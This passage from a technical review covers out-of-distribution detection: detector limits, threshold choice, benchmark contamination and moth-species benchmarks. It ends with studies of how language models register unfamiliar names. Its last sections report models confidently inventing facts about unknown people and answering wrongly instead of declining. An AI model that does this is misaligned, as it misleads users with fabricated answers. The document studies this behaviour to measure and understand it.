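Pretraining on a large, varied collection should help for the same reason that training on extra classes does. Li and colleagues confirmed that it helps, but slowly. The largest of the twelve models tested on ImageNet-OOD, a DINOv2 transformer pretrained on 142 million images, still had an irreducible error of over 5%, so the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95. The best of six detection scores did worse than the oracle on every model.

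Some apparent gains from pretraining arise because the encoder has already learned about the classes treated as new. In a separate comparison of 54 models, detection on ImageNet-OOD was much better for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet-OOD images come from. The ImageNet-OOD classes were missing only from the final label list. This earlier learning is a problem for a benchmark, although it helps a working system.

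Newer encoders have continued to improve. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) used the Mahalanobis distance with three sizes of DINOv3 and treated 200 ImageNet classes as known. From the smallest model to the largest, the AUROC rose from 0.714 to 0.865 on SSB-hard and from 0.700 to 0.908 on NINCO, two collections of unknown classes that are similar to the known ones. The choice of score also mattered less with the largest model. A more elaborate detector trailed the Mahalanobis distance by an average of 0.093 with the smallest model and only 0.005 with the largest.

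A stronger encoder doesn't help with every class. Some unknown classes are so close to known ones that a classifier accepts them with high confidence, and Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) found in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* that stronger encoders can make this worse.

### Why the likelihood of an input is not enough

A generative model avoids class labels altogether. It learns p(x), how likely an input x is under the distribution of known data, and a detector can then reject unlikely inputs. But the probability that an input is unknown is

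P(unknown | x) = π q(x) / (π q(x) + (1 − π) p(x))

where π is the share of unknown inputs in use and q(x) is how likely x is among them. For a fixed π, the ranking of inputs depends on the ratio q(x)/p(x), and p(x) is only half of it. Suppose one photograph has p = 0.01 and q = 0.02, and another has p = 0.001 and q = 0.0001. The first is ten times as likely under the known data, yet its ratio is 2 and the other's is 0.1, so the first is more likely to be unknown.

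Li and colleagues show that even a perfect model of p(x) may not give the best detector. For example, known inputs might follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unknown inputs one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. The correct model of the known data treats −2 and 2 as equally unlikely and gives an AUROC of 0.86. The best detector ranks larger values as more likely to be unknown, which gives 0.92. A generative model can approach that ranking only by moving its centre towards minus infinity, where it fits the known data very badly.

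Likelihood also depends on how many subtypes each category contains. If half of a collection shows 1,000 breeds of dog and the other half shows 10 breeds of cat, a model that tracks breeds will assign a typical dog one hundredth the likelihood of a typical cat. A detector based on likelihood would therefore tend to flag dogs as unfamiliar, although both animals are known.

The same conflict appears in trained models. When Li and colleagues deliberately worsened a statistical model of ImageNet features by moving its covariance towards the identity matrix, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. A diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately without having trained on them. Barkley and colleagues cite earlier work in which the likelihood from a diffusion model trained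 on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.091 for separating CIFAR-10 from photographs of house numbers. The model nearly always assigned the house numbers higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 images.

Some researchers instead measure typicality, which means checking whether an input has the properties that most known inputs share. They still have to decide which properties to check, and the result can depend on that choice. In a high-dimensional bell-shaped distribution, for example, the density is highest at the centre, but almost no data lies there because nearly all points are at a similar distance from it. A detector that checks distance from the centre would reject an input at the centre, but one that checks the average of the coordinates would accept it.

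Zhang and Wischik conclude in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the ratio is the principled quantity to use. Estimating q is difficult because it requires examples of the unknown inputs or assumptions about them. The oracle avoids this difficulty by using real examples of one unknown class.

### How far the argument goes

Li and colleagues are right about differences that the encoder has removed. Their stronger claim, that the whole approach is misspecified, doesn't make existing detectors useless, because a score that measures the wrong quantity can still be related to the right one.

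Suppose 200 of 10,000 inputs belong to unknown classes. A detector that accepts 66.5% of unknown inputs and 95% of known ones would flag about 67 of the 200, along with 490 known inputs. Unknown inputs would make up 12% of the flagged inputs, compared with 2% of all inputs, so a person looking for missing categories would find them six times as fast as by checking inputs at random. But the misses can cluster in particular classes, so a class like the striped surfaces might hardly appear among the flagged inputs.

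Later work also suggests that the oracle makes detectors look worse than they are. Lee and Kang trained linear separators on some collections of unknown images and tested them on a collection they had never seen. These are the AUROCs, averaged over 11 ImageNet models and six CIFAR-100 architectures:

| Score | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear separator, tested on new images from the unknown collection it trained on | 0.989 | 0.945 |
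| Linear separator, tested on an unseen collection | 0.917 | 0.747 |
| Distance-based score that uses no unknown images | 0.891 | 0.808 |

Most of the separator's advantage came from recognising a particular collection of unknown images rather than novelty in general. On CIFAR-100, when tested on a collection it had not seen, it did worse than a score that had used no unknown images. An all-purpose detector can therefore realistically achieve less than the oracle suggests. The result also supports Li and colleagues' point that the useful features differ between unknown classes.

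Published responses have largely accepted the argument. Balachandran calls his findings complementary to it. In 19 settings with images, text and documents, a supervised linear classifier separated known from unknown inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and detectors without such supervision usually did worse. But the gap was only 0.02 to 0.10 for most unknown classes that were similar to the known ones, and almost zero for some that were very different. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) cites the argument and adds that the choice of unknown examples shapes the detection task itself, though it still uses the task to compare measures of uncertainty.

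The added class did better in the 2026 comparison by van den Bergh and colleagues than the keyboard experiment would suggest. It often improved detection, but the known unknowns in that comparison were varied, real images related to the unknown classes. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' condition.

### Testing a suspected missing class

The oracle is most useful when someone already suspects that a particular class is missing. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) used it in this way to find out why 15 detectors failed on networks that predict the properties of materials. All 15 had an average AUROC between 0.49 and 0.54. For networks that predicted refractive index or shear modulus, a linear separator averaged 0.60 and came close to 1 for some types of material, so the features contained part of the difference and the detectors missed it. For three other properties, the separator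 stayed at about 0.50. The materials often differed substantially in chemical composition, but this information was missing from the features.

These networks predict numbers instead of classes, but the same procedure works for a classifier:

1. **Collect examples.** Find some images of the suspected class, such as foxes, and an equal number of known images from the same cameras or users. Include plenty from the class that absorbs the new one, in this case dogs. Check that the model never trained on foxes under another label.
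2. **Train the separator.** Save the feature vectors and fit a regularised linear classifier to tell foxes from known images. Use five-fold cross-validation: train on four-fifths of the images, test on the rest, and rotate. Keep near-identical images in the same fold. Testing on the training images would be worthless, because with more features than images a linear classifier can usually separate any two groups perfectly.
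3. **Compare with chance.** Shuffle the labels 100 times and repeat the test each time. If no shuffled run matches the real AUROC, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Small samples are noisy: with 30 images in each group, chance results have a standard error of about 0.075, so an AUROC of 0.60 means little. With 200 in each group, it falls to about 0.03.
4. **Change the source.** Test the separator on foxes and dogs from a camera it has not seen. If it fails there, it may have learned the camera or the background.
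5. **Run the existing detector on the same images.** Compare its AUROC with the separator's, both for foxes against all known images and for foxes against dogs alone.

| Separator | Existing detector | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Near chance | Near chance | Change the representation |
| Works on new sources | Near chance | Try another score, or use the separator to flag this class |
| Works on new sources | Works | Keep the detector |
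| Works only on the original source | Any result | Collect more varied examples and repeat the test |

Three checks are useful before blaming the encoder for a failed test. The first is whether people can recognise the class in the images at the resolution the model receives. The next two are whether a small nonlinear classifier can separate the class, and whether the same test succeeds on a known class with the same number of images. If 30 beagle images are easy to separate from images of other known classes but 30 fox images are not, the sample size is probably not the problem.

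If the separator still fails, a new score computed from the same features is unlikely to help. The quickest alternative is to test features from an earlier layer or a large pretrained encoder, since neither requires retraining. If either set of features separates the foxes, a detector can use it while the original model continues to assign the labels. Otherwise, the encoder needs retraining with foxes and related animals as separate classes. Repeating the test on images left out of that training will show whether the new features separate the foxes.

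## Setting the threshold and testing the detector

Even when a score separates an unknown class from the known ones, someone has to choose the threshold. A stricter threshold rejects more unknown inputs but also more known ones. Papers summarise this trade-off with several measures, and a detector can do well on one and fail on another.

### What each measure hides

AUROC averages over every threshold, including ones that nobody would use. Suppose detector A scores 90% of unknown images below every known image and the other 10% above every known image. Detector B scores 10% of known images below every unknown image and the other 90% above every unknown image. Both have an AUROC of 0.90, but at the threshold that accepts 95% of known images, A accepts 10% of the unknown images and B accepts all of them.

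Researchers call that last figure FPR@95, the false positive rate when the detector accepts 95% of known inputs. It can also mislead, because it describes only one threshold. If detector B's users could tolerate rejecting 10% of known images instead of 5%, B would accept no unknown images.

Neither measure checks whether the accepted images get the right label. For that, van den Bergh and colleagues compute two rates at each threshold θ:

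CCR(θ) = known inputs with the right label and a score of at least θ / all known inputs

FPR(θ) = unknown inputs with a score of at least θ / all unknown inputs

The open-set classification rate curve plots the correct classification rate (CCR) against FPR as the threshold changes. When the system accepts every input, CCR equals the classifier's ordinary accuracy. The area under the curve is the combined score used in the earlier comparison of training methods.

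AUROC can stay the same while a model gets much worse at identifying known species. In *Open-Insect*, a benchmark of moth photographs, Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025) tested ReAct, which limits unusually large activations, on moths from northeastern North America. When they took the species labels from the limited activations instead of the original ones, the AUROC stayed at 0.818, but accuracy on known species fell from 89.8% to 21.9% and the area under the curve fell from 0.766 to 0.195.

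The area also doesn't show whether anyone can find a good threshold. Operational open-set accuracy tests this by choosing a threshold on validation data and then measuring accuracy on test data, with equal weight for known and unknown inputs. According to Rabinowitz and colleagues, Cruz and colleagues proposed it for engineers who must predict a system's accuracy before deploying it. On Central American moths, a score called ODIN had an area of 0.781, close to the 0.795 of the maximum softmax probability, but its operational accuracy was 42.5%, compared with 80.6% for softmax. ODIN's chosen threshold evidently rejected almost nothing, since the classifier was 85% accurate on known species and accepting every image would also have given 42.5%.

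### From rates to daily counts

Operational accuracy gives unknown inputs half the weight, but they may be rare in use. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs a day, of which 1% are unknown. At its threshold, it accepts 95% of known inputs and 60% of unknown ones, slightly better than the average that Li and colleagues measured for softmax. The system flags 495 of the 9,900 known inputs and 40 of the 100 unknown ones. Only 40 of the 535 flags, or about 7.5%, are correct, and the system accepts the other 60 unknown inputs.

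If π is the share of unknown inputs, and the system rejects a share r_U of unknown inputs and r_K of known ones, then

share of flags that are right = π r_U / (π r_U + (1 − π) r_K)

If 20% of inputs were unknown instead of 1%, 67% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Precision measured on a test set with equal numbers of known and unknown images is therefore a poor estimate of precision in a system where unknown inputs are rare.

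The next table shows how the counts change with the threshold if the scores of known and unknown inputs follow bell curves of equal width. Under this assumption, this detector has an AUROC of about 0.84.

| Known inputs accepted | Known inputs flagged | Unknown inputs flagged | Flags that are right | Unknown inputs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 17 | 15% | 83 |
| 95% | 495 | 40 | 7.5% | 60 |
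| 90% | 990 | 54 | 5.2% | 46 |
| 80% | 1,980 | 71 | 3.5% | 29 |

Moving from the second row to the last halves the number of unknown inputs that pass but quadruples the number of false flags. Overall accuracy doesn't help choose between the rows, because a system that never flagged anything would be right about whether an input was known 99% of the time, compared with 94.5% for the 95% threshold.

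The choice depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a false flag counts as 1 unit of loss, perhaps a minute of a reviewer's time, and a missed unknown input counts as M units. The daily loss is then the number of known inputs flagged plus M times the number of unknown inputs that pass. If M is 20, the 95% threshold has the lowest loss of the four, at 495 + 20 × 60 = 1,695 units. If M is 100, the 80% threshold has the lowest, at 4,880. If M is 5, accepting every input gives a loss of 500, which is lower than any row in the table.

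If missing an unknown input is M times as bad as a false alarm, a detector should generally flag an input when the probability that it is unknown exceeds 1/(1 + M), or about 5% when M is 20. Most teams can't estimate that probability for a single input, but they can measure the rates of misses and false alarms at a range of thresholds and calculate the total harm from errors at each one. If reviewers can check only 200 inputs a day, the team may have to choose the threshold that produces 200 flags a day.

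### Whether the threshold carries over

A team can choose a threshold that lets a set share of known inputs pass using only images of known classes that the model did not train on. To control the share of unknown inputs that pass, the team also needs examples of unknown classes, and the final test should use different unknown classes.

In *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification*, BC, Chaudhary and Nepal (2026) tested whether a threshold carries over to new unknowns, using a system that identifies cattle from muzzle photographs and must reject unenrolled animals. They divided 249 animals into 124 known, 50 unknown for setting the threshold and 75 unknown for the test. They set the threshold aiming to accept 1% of the photographs of unknown animals. In the test, one model accepted 1.03% and the other 2.44%, even though the second separated known from unknown animals better. A good AUROC therefore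 doesn't guarantee that a threshold will carry over, and a threshold taken from another study is even less likely to carry over.

### Keeping unknown classes out of training

A valid test holds out whole classes, since foxes are not an unknown class for a model that has trained on some photographs of them. In a test on scanned documents, Balachandran accidentally treated memos as unknown, although the model had trained on memos and the detector had used them as examples of familiar documents. The AUROC was 0.326, well below chance. After he deleted the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

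To spot this mistake without retraining, he also proposes checking whether the oracle's AUROC is near 1 while the best ordinary detector's is below 0.65. In controlled trials, this pattern appeared in 18 of 20 tests with a leaked class and in 1 of 32 clean tests.

Duplicates can cause similar trouble. BC and colleagues removed 19 identities from their dataset because each was an animal already filed under another name. In an early version of their test, with the threshold set to accept 0.1% of unknown animals, the system accepted and correctly named only 23.8% of the photographs of enrolled cattle, and results varied enormously between runs. Only one or two photographs of unknown animals determine such a strict threshold, so a single duplicate can move it. Some "unknown" animals had also been in the training data, and the researchers had used the same photographs to choose the model version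 and to calculate its final score. After the researchers corrected these faults, the two models reached 93.6% and 96.1%.

### Grading closeness and controlling style

The held-out classes should range from very similar to the learned classes to very different from them, with results reported separately for each level of similarity. A detector for the cat–dog model might reject nearly every sofa but accept nearly every fox, and an average over both would hide this difference. One way to grade classes is by their distance from the learned classes in a hierarchy such as species, genus and family. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) does this, assuming that classes further apart in the hierarchy also look less alike.

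The unknown images should also come from the same kind of source as the known ones. *ImageNet-OOD* shows why by testing detectors on five networks with random weights. These networks had learned nothing, so the detectors should have performed at chance. They did on new classes photographed in the usual ImageNet style, but they rated blurred photographs as unknown and noisy ones as known.

Style differences can also make a new method look better than it is. The study compared detectors on 13 trained networks, using one set of unknown images from a different source and another in ImageNet's own style. On the first set, the maximum logit beat the maximum softmax probability by 0.033 in AUROC, and ViM beat it by 0.043. On the second, the maximum logit's lead fell to 0.007 and ViM no longer had one. Even the 0.007 gain was of doubtful value, because the maximum logit ranked the unknown images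 about the same as softmax did and gained by giving higher scores to known images that the classifier had mislabelled.

The researchers built the second collection from the larger ImageNet-21K. They removed every class above or below one of ImageNet's thousand classes in the hierarchy, such as "frozen dessert", which includes "ice cream". They also removed all living things, because their part of the hierarchy is inconsistent, and classes that people can't reliably tell apart in photographs, such as violas and violins. They spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand and 6 more checking images. The final collection has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

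### Unknown images that show a known class

Many older test sets were built without such checks. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, examined 400 random images from each of 12 collections that researchers had used as unknown inputs for ImageNet models. In three of the collections, more than half of the images showed an ImageNet class.

Sometimes the test categories overlap with the learned ones, as "hayfield" in the Places collection does with "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases a known object also appears in the picture, such as a plate next to a table knife. A detector that accepts these images is right, but the test counts each one as an error. This penalises better models, since they are more likely to recognise a small object in the background. Removing such images from the Species collection lowered the measured FPR@95 of one transformer by about 26 percentage points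 with softmax and 33 with the Mahalanobis distance.

The same researchers built NINCO to avoid the problem. They inspected every image themselves, with the model's five most likely classes on screen as a reminder of what to look for, and discarded doubtful cases. NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes.

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) found that ImageNet's validation set contains mislabelled photographs that show none of its thousand classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish, labelled "electric ray". Two annotators independently judged 2,597 candidate images with help from a language model's description and a reverse image search, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. They confirmed that 655 images showed none of the classes, found a known class in 962 and could not decide on 980.

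The table combines the audit with results from Rozumnyi and colleagues for EVA02-L, a large transformer. They tried 21 detectors and reported the best one for each collection, so the last column is optimistic.

| Test collection | Images that show a known class | Images accepted at FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% |
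| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| NINCO | Removed by hand | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | Removed by hand | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Removed by hand | 65.0% |

On OpenImage-O, the detector accepts barely more images than actually show a known class, so it may be making very few real mistakes. The audit also gives reason to doubt some results described earlier. SSB-hard was one of the two difficult collections in Müller and Hein's comparison of 44 models. The striped pictures in Textures often show zebras, an ImageNet class, which may partly explain the trouble Li and colleagues had with striped surfaces.

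The 65% for Fi-ImageNet-1k is an extreme case because people had already mistaken these images for a known class. It is a useful estimate for unknown inputs that closely resemble known ones, but too pessimistic for a typical unfamiliar photograph.

Even a small set of unknown images can give a fairly precise estimate of FPR@95. If the images are independent, the standard error is at most 1/(2√n) for n images, which is about 2 percentage points for 655 images and 9 points for 30 fox photographs. A detector tends to catch or miss photographs of the same class together, so the true uncertainty is usually larger.

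### Classes that the model has already seen

A test set with no known classes can still fail to test novelty if the encoder was pretrained on the "unknown" classes. This is the case when ImageNet-OOD is used to test models pretrained on ImageNet-21K. A detector that does well on such a test may not do well on classes that were absent from pretraining.

*Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, warns that this exposure can inflate scores and that the usual tests don't avoid it because their objects are too common. Exposure to particular images matters too, as *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that OpenCLIP did better on ImageNet pictures that had leaked into its training data than on a random sample.

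Recent benchmarks deal with this in different ways:

- **Training from scratch.** Van den Bergh and colleagues did this, which rules out earlier exposure but leaves open how a pretrained model would do.
- **Estimating the overlap.** *OODBench* (2026) compared its type of test images with the training data of open models. It concluded, with 95% confidence, that the overlap is at most 5% for at least 90% of such models. Any particular model could still be an exception.
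- **Using specialised images.** The 2025 survey recommends pathology slides and satellite photographs, which are rarer on the web.
- **Measuring recognition directly.** Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, tested which of 560 concepts each of 37 image–text models could recognise. Later models were not always better, so a model's release date is a poor guide to what it has learned.

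A more direct solution is to photograph things that nobody has named yet.

### Moths new to science

Over 80% of insect species have no scientific description, so a camera that monitors insects will regularly record unknown classes. Open-Insect tests classifiers of moth species from three regions: northeastern North America, with 2,497 known species, western Europe, with 2,603, and Central America, with 636. Each region has three groups of unknown images:

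- **Local moths** come from the region or a narrow strip around it but are absent from the training data. They stand in for undiscovered species.
- **Australian moths**, 4,662 species in all, stand in for species that people have introduced from elsewhere.
- **Non-moths** are mostly other insects, along with some spiders and their relatives.

The benchmark also supplies thousands of other moth species as known unknowns. Chen and colleagues left out any genus that appeared among the unknown moths but not among the known ones, because a model could otherwise learn to reject the whole genus.

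They compared 38 methods, all with a ResNet-50. These are the AUROCs of five types of method discussed earlier, for North America, which has many known species, and Central America, which has few. The last two types of method use the additional species in training.

| Method | North America: local | North America: Australian | North America: non-moths | Central America: local | Central America: Australian | Central America: non-moths |
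|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.867 | 0.936 | 0.943 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 |
| Maximum logit | 0.738 | 0.794 | 0.914 | 0.865 | 0.879 | 0.916 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.736 | 0.792 | 0.944 | 0.821 | 0.835 | 0.921 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.798 | 0.863 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.940 | 0.921 |
| Added class | 0.855 | 0.941 | 0.900 | 0.878 | 0.897 | 0.911 |

Unknown local moths were the hardest to detect, probably because they are the most closely related to the known species. In North America, 75% of the unknown local species share a genus with a known species, compared with 12% of the unknown Australian species. The simple softmax score did surprisingly well. On local moths in North America, it beat the maximum logit by 0.129, a much larger gap than the maximum logit's usual lead on ImageNet.

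Some methods also gave very different results when the researchers retrained the same network. On North American local moths, a nearest-neighbour detector had AUROCs of 0.77, 0.39 and 0.77 in three runs, so a test with only one run could have placed it either well above chance or below it.

Pretraining on related species seems to help detect species the encoder has not seen. Chen and colleagues compared two transformers on Central American moths, one pretrained on ImageNet and the other, BioCLIP, on images of living things. After they excluded unknown species that appeared in BioCLIP's training data, BioCLIP still had an AUROC of 0.902 on local moths with the softmax score, compared with 0.850 for the ImageNet model.

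To check that the classifier relied on the moths, the researchers covered either the moth or the background in 2,292 photographs. The AUROC fell from 0.800 to 0.466 when the moth was covered, but only to 0.760 when the background was. Anyone with a tool for outlining objects can repeat this check on their own test set.

The most realistic part of the benchmark is 197 photographs from Barro Colorado Island in Panama. They show 133 species the classifier had not seen, 59 of which are probably new to science. The DNA of these 59 differs by more than 1.5% from the closest match in a reference database, a common cut-off between sibling species. Chen and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag fewer than 5% of images of known species, since few taxonomists are available to check flagged images. Detectors with a higher AUROC on the local moths generally caught more of the Panama species.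 This is good evidence that described species can stand in for undescribed ones when comparing detectors, although 197 images are too few to distinguish between detectors with similar results.

*CUBE* (2026) has since set a new best result on the Central American moths. Each additional species tends to resemble only a few known ones, so CUBE learns a separate boundary around those few instead of treating all unknown moths alike.

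Open-Insect contains high-resolution photographs, while automatic camera traps often produce poorer ones. A monitoring project could use the benchmark to shortlist detectors, but it should set the threshold with photographs from its own cameras.

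## Unknown names, words and objects in language and image-text models

A language model writes its answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it makes a softmax forced choice among all the tokens in its vocabulary, about 152,000 of them in the small model Qwen3-1.7B. It can combine these tokens to write any name, including names that nobody listed in advance, and it can also write "I don't know". Unlike the cat–dog classifier, it therefore always has a correct reply available for something unfamiliar, but it doesn't always give that reply.

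For language and image-text models, "no learned category" can mean several things. The model may have learned nothing about a name, such as that of an obscure athlete, or it may have a token that it hardly saw in training. In other cases, the input fits nothing on a list that somebody else supplied, as when a bank's chatbot receives a request that matches none of its functions or an exam question offers four wrong options. The model may interpret the request correctly and still choose a wrong entry because its instructions require it to choose one.

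### How a language model registers an unfamiliar name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked inside Google's Gemma 2 models for signs that a name is familiar. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to concepts people can recognise.

The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, counted it as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. Each direction then got a score:

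s = share of unknown names on which it is active − share of known names on which it is active

A direction active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. To find a direction that worked for all four types of name, the researchers chose the one whose lowest score across the types was highest. They found a direction for known names the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

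The best directions were in the middle layers. The direction for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan", to a film called *20 Angry Men* and to a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", so names that closely resemble famous ones can still register as unknown. It was also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. These songs are a useful check because the other labels came from the model's own mistakes, and a model can get facts wrong about a name it recognises.

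To find out whether these directions affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the internal vector x while the chat version of the model processed a question:

x_new = x + αd

Here d is the direction and α is the strength of the push. The experiment used 100 questions about unknown names. Pushing along the "unknown" direction made the smaller Gemma model decline nearly every question. Pushing along the "known" direction made refusals slightly rarer, and the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The direction therefore helps cause refusals. However, the pushes were large, about twice the length of x, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

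Whether the model recognizes a name also affects how it retrieves facts. Some of its later components copy information from the name to the place where the answer begins, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction to the model's representation of a famous name reduced that attention. The model then had less access to facts it had learned and was more likely to decline to answer.

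### Familiar names switch off a default refusal

More of the mechanism is visible in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. *Circuit Tracing* describes a method that substitutes more interpretable components for parts of a model and then follows the computation from step to step. Applied to Haiku, the method exposed a circuit that refuses by default:

1. Any question put to the assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology.
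2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. If the model knows the person, features specific to that person activate "known answer" features. These suppress both of the other groups, and the model answers.

Haiku answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When the question is about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it gives its default response, an apology, because nothing suppresses that response. Artificially activating the "known answer" features during the Batkin question made the model name an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing those features during the Jordan question sometimes produced words suggesting uncertainty.

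The circuit is only a partial explanation. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the Jordan question, and the interventions that did work were much stronger than the features' natural activity.

A model can invent an answer about a half-familiar name because it can recognise the name without having learned the fact requested. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper that other people had written. His name weakly activated the "known answer" features, which held back the refusal, and the model gave a plausible guess. When an intervention suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

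A small test of Gemma 2 2B suggests that the content of such a guess can come from the features of a known name. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that the model completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at a probability of 72.8%. For Michael Batkin, its top answer was golf, at 12.1%. Adding Jordan's features to Batkin's name at twice their strength raised the probability of basketball from 3.4% to 12.5%. This made basketball the top answer, though most of the probability still went to other words.

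This default refusal resembles what the Familiarity Hypothesis describes in image classifiers, since in both cases a lack of familiar features leads to rejection. The comparison is an inference that none of these experiments tested. The two cases also clearly differ, because language models have a direction that becomes active for unknown names, and developers train chat models to decline. If the comparison holds, language models should have the same weakness as image classifiers, and a familiar name would hide a missing fact the way a cat on a sofa hides the sofa from a detector.

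The form of a name may be enough to mislead a model. *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, from the German infection research centre HZI, points out that species names follow a rigid international format. An invented name in that format therefore looks as authentic as a real one. Invented names test a model better when they have the same form as real names in the field, since obvious nonsense would be too easy to reject.

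### When small models decline and when they invent

A model that declines some questions may be responding to their wording rather than to a gap in its knowledge. If a test compares easy questions about the past with questions about events after training, the year in the question is almost enough to predict the result. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, built the ConfabQA test to separate the effect of wording from that of missing knowledge. Its 784 questions cover science, history, culture and cinema. Some ask about obscure facts that were probably in the training data but that a small model is likely to get wrong, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars.

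Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 questions correctly, declined 147 and gave wrong answers to 402. Kazei's figures break down as follows:

| Type of question | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, before the cutoff | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the cutoff | 95 | 147 | 246 |

The model refused only questions dated after its training cutoff. It never refused the obscure questions, and it gave twice as many wrong answers to them as right ones. It evidently used dates as a cue for refusing, since almost every post-cutoff question includes a year. The choice of questions may partly explain the pattern, because Kazei wrote 330 of the post-cutoff ones to elicit refusals.

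The model's token probabilities didn't reveal the inventions either. They averaged about 0.90 in correct answers and 0.86 in the other answers, and the two groups overlapped heavily. The most confident inventions averaged about 0.95.

Kazei then tested whether the model's hidden state could be used to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether it would decline to answer or invent an answer. He trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the hidden state at the end of the question. For comparison, he trained other classifiers on features of the question alone, such as its words, length, year and subject. Only the probe's lead over the best of these is evidence that the hidden state adds information.

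On questions that the models declined or got wrong, the probe was more accurate than the best prompt-only classifier by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B, the lead was 2.2 points, which is within the variation between rounds of the test. But on two other question sets, a similar probe for Llama led by 18 to 25 points.

Predicting whether an answer will be correct was harder. For Qwen, the hidden state added at most about 3 points, which could be noise. Llama's state added 21 to 25 points on the two other sets, and most of that gain remained when Kazei trained the probe on one set of questions and tested it on another. This may be because Llama's developers trained it to decline questions that it had answered confidently and wrongly. Ferrando and colleagues found a direction in an earlier Gemma chat model that predicted wrong answers with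 an AUROC of 0.73. By Kazei's standard, that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well the wording of the questions alone would predict wrong answers.

The hidden state can reveal an upcoming refusal, but changing that state doesn't reliably cause one. When Kazei pushed Qwen's hidden state in the direction of refusal, the model began its replies with the opening words of a refusal, but only about a third became real refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to start with those words worked equally well. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into invented answers and left correct answers intact, so the direction seems to control how the reply begins, not what the model knows.

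Kazei found no concentrated feature for confabulation. He suggests that Qwen attempts an answer by default and invents one when it lacks the necessary fact. Haiku's default is the opposite. The two models differ in size, training and the tools used to study them, so language models may not share a single default. Failing to find a feature in one small model is also weak evidence that other models lack one.

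*Abstention geometry* gives evidence that Llama 3.1 8B represents whether a question has an answer, and that this representation is distinct from the model's tendency to abstain. A monitoring tool that reads the model's internal state might therefore flag an unanswerable question even when the model answers it.

### How often leading models guess

Much larger models also answer questions when they don't know the fact, though how often they do so varies greatly between models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a test of factual knowledge. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, science, the humanities and software engineering.

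The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so the rate is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly instead of declining or answering in part.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. After an October update to the questions, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% and Gemini 4 Argon had 4%.

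The rate can rise as a model learns more. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, gives 5 partial answers and declines 15. Its rate is 20 incorrect answers out of the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to the 15 questions it had declined, its rate rises to 20 out of 25, or 80%, although it makes no more mistakes.

A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either, since a program that declined every question would score 0%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis found that a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on the older version of the test, at 1%.

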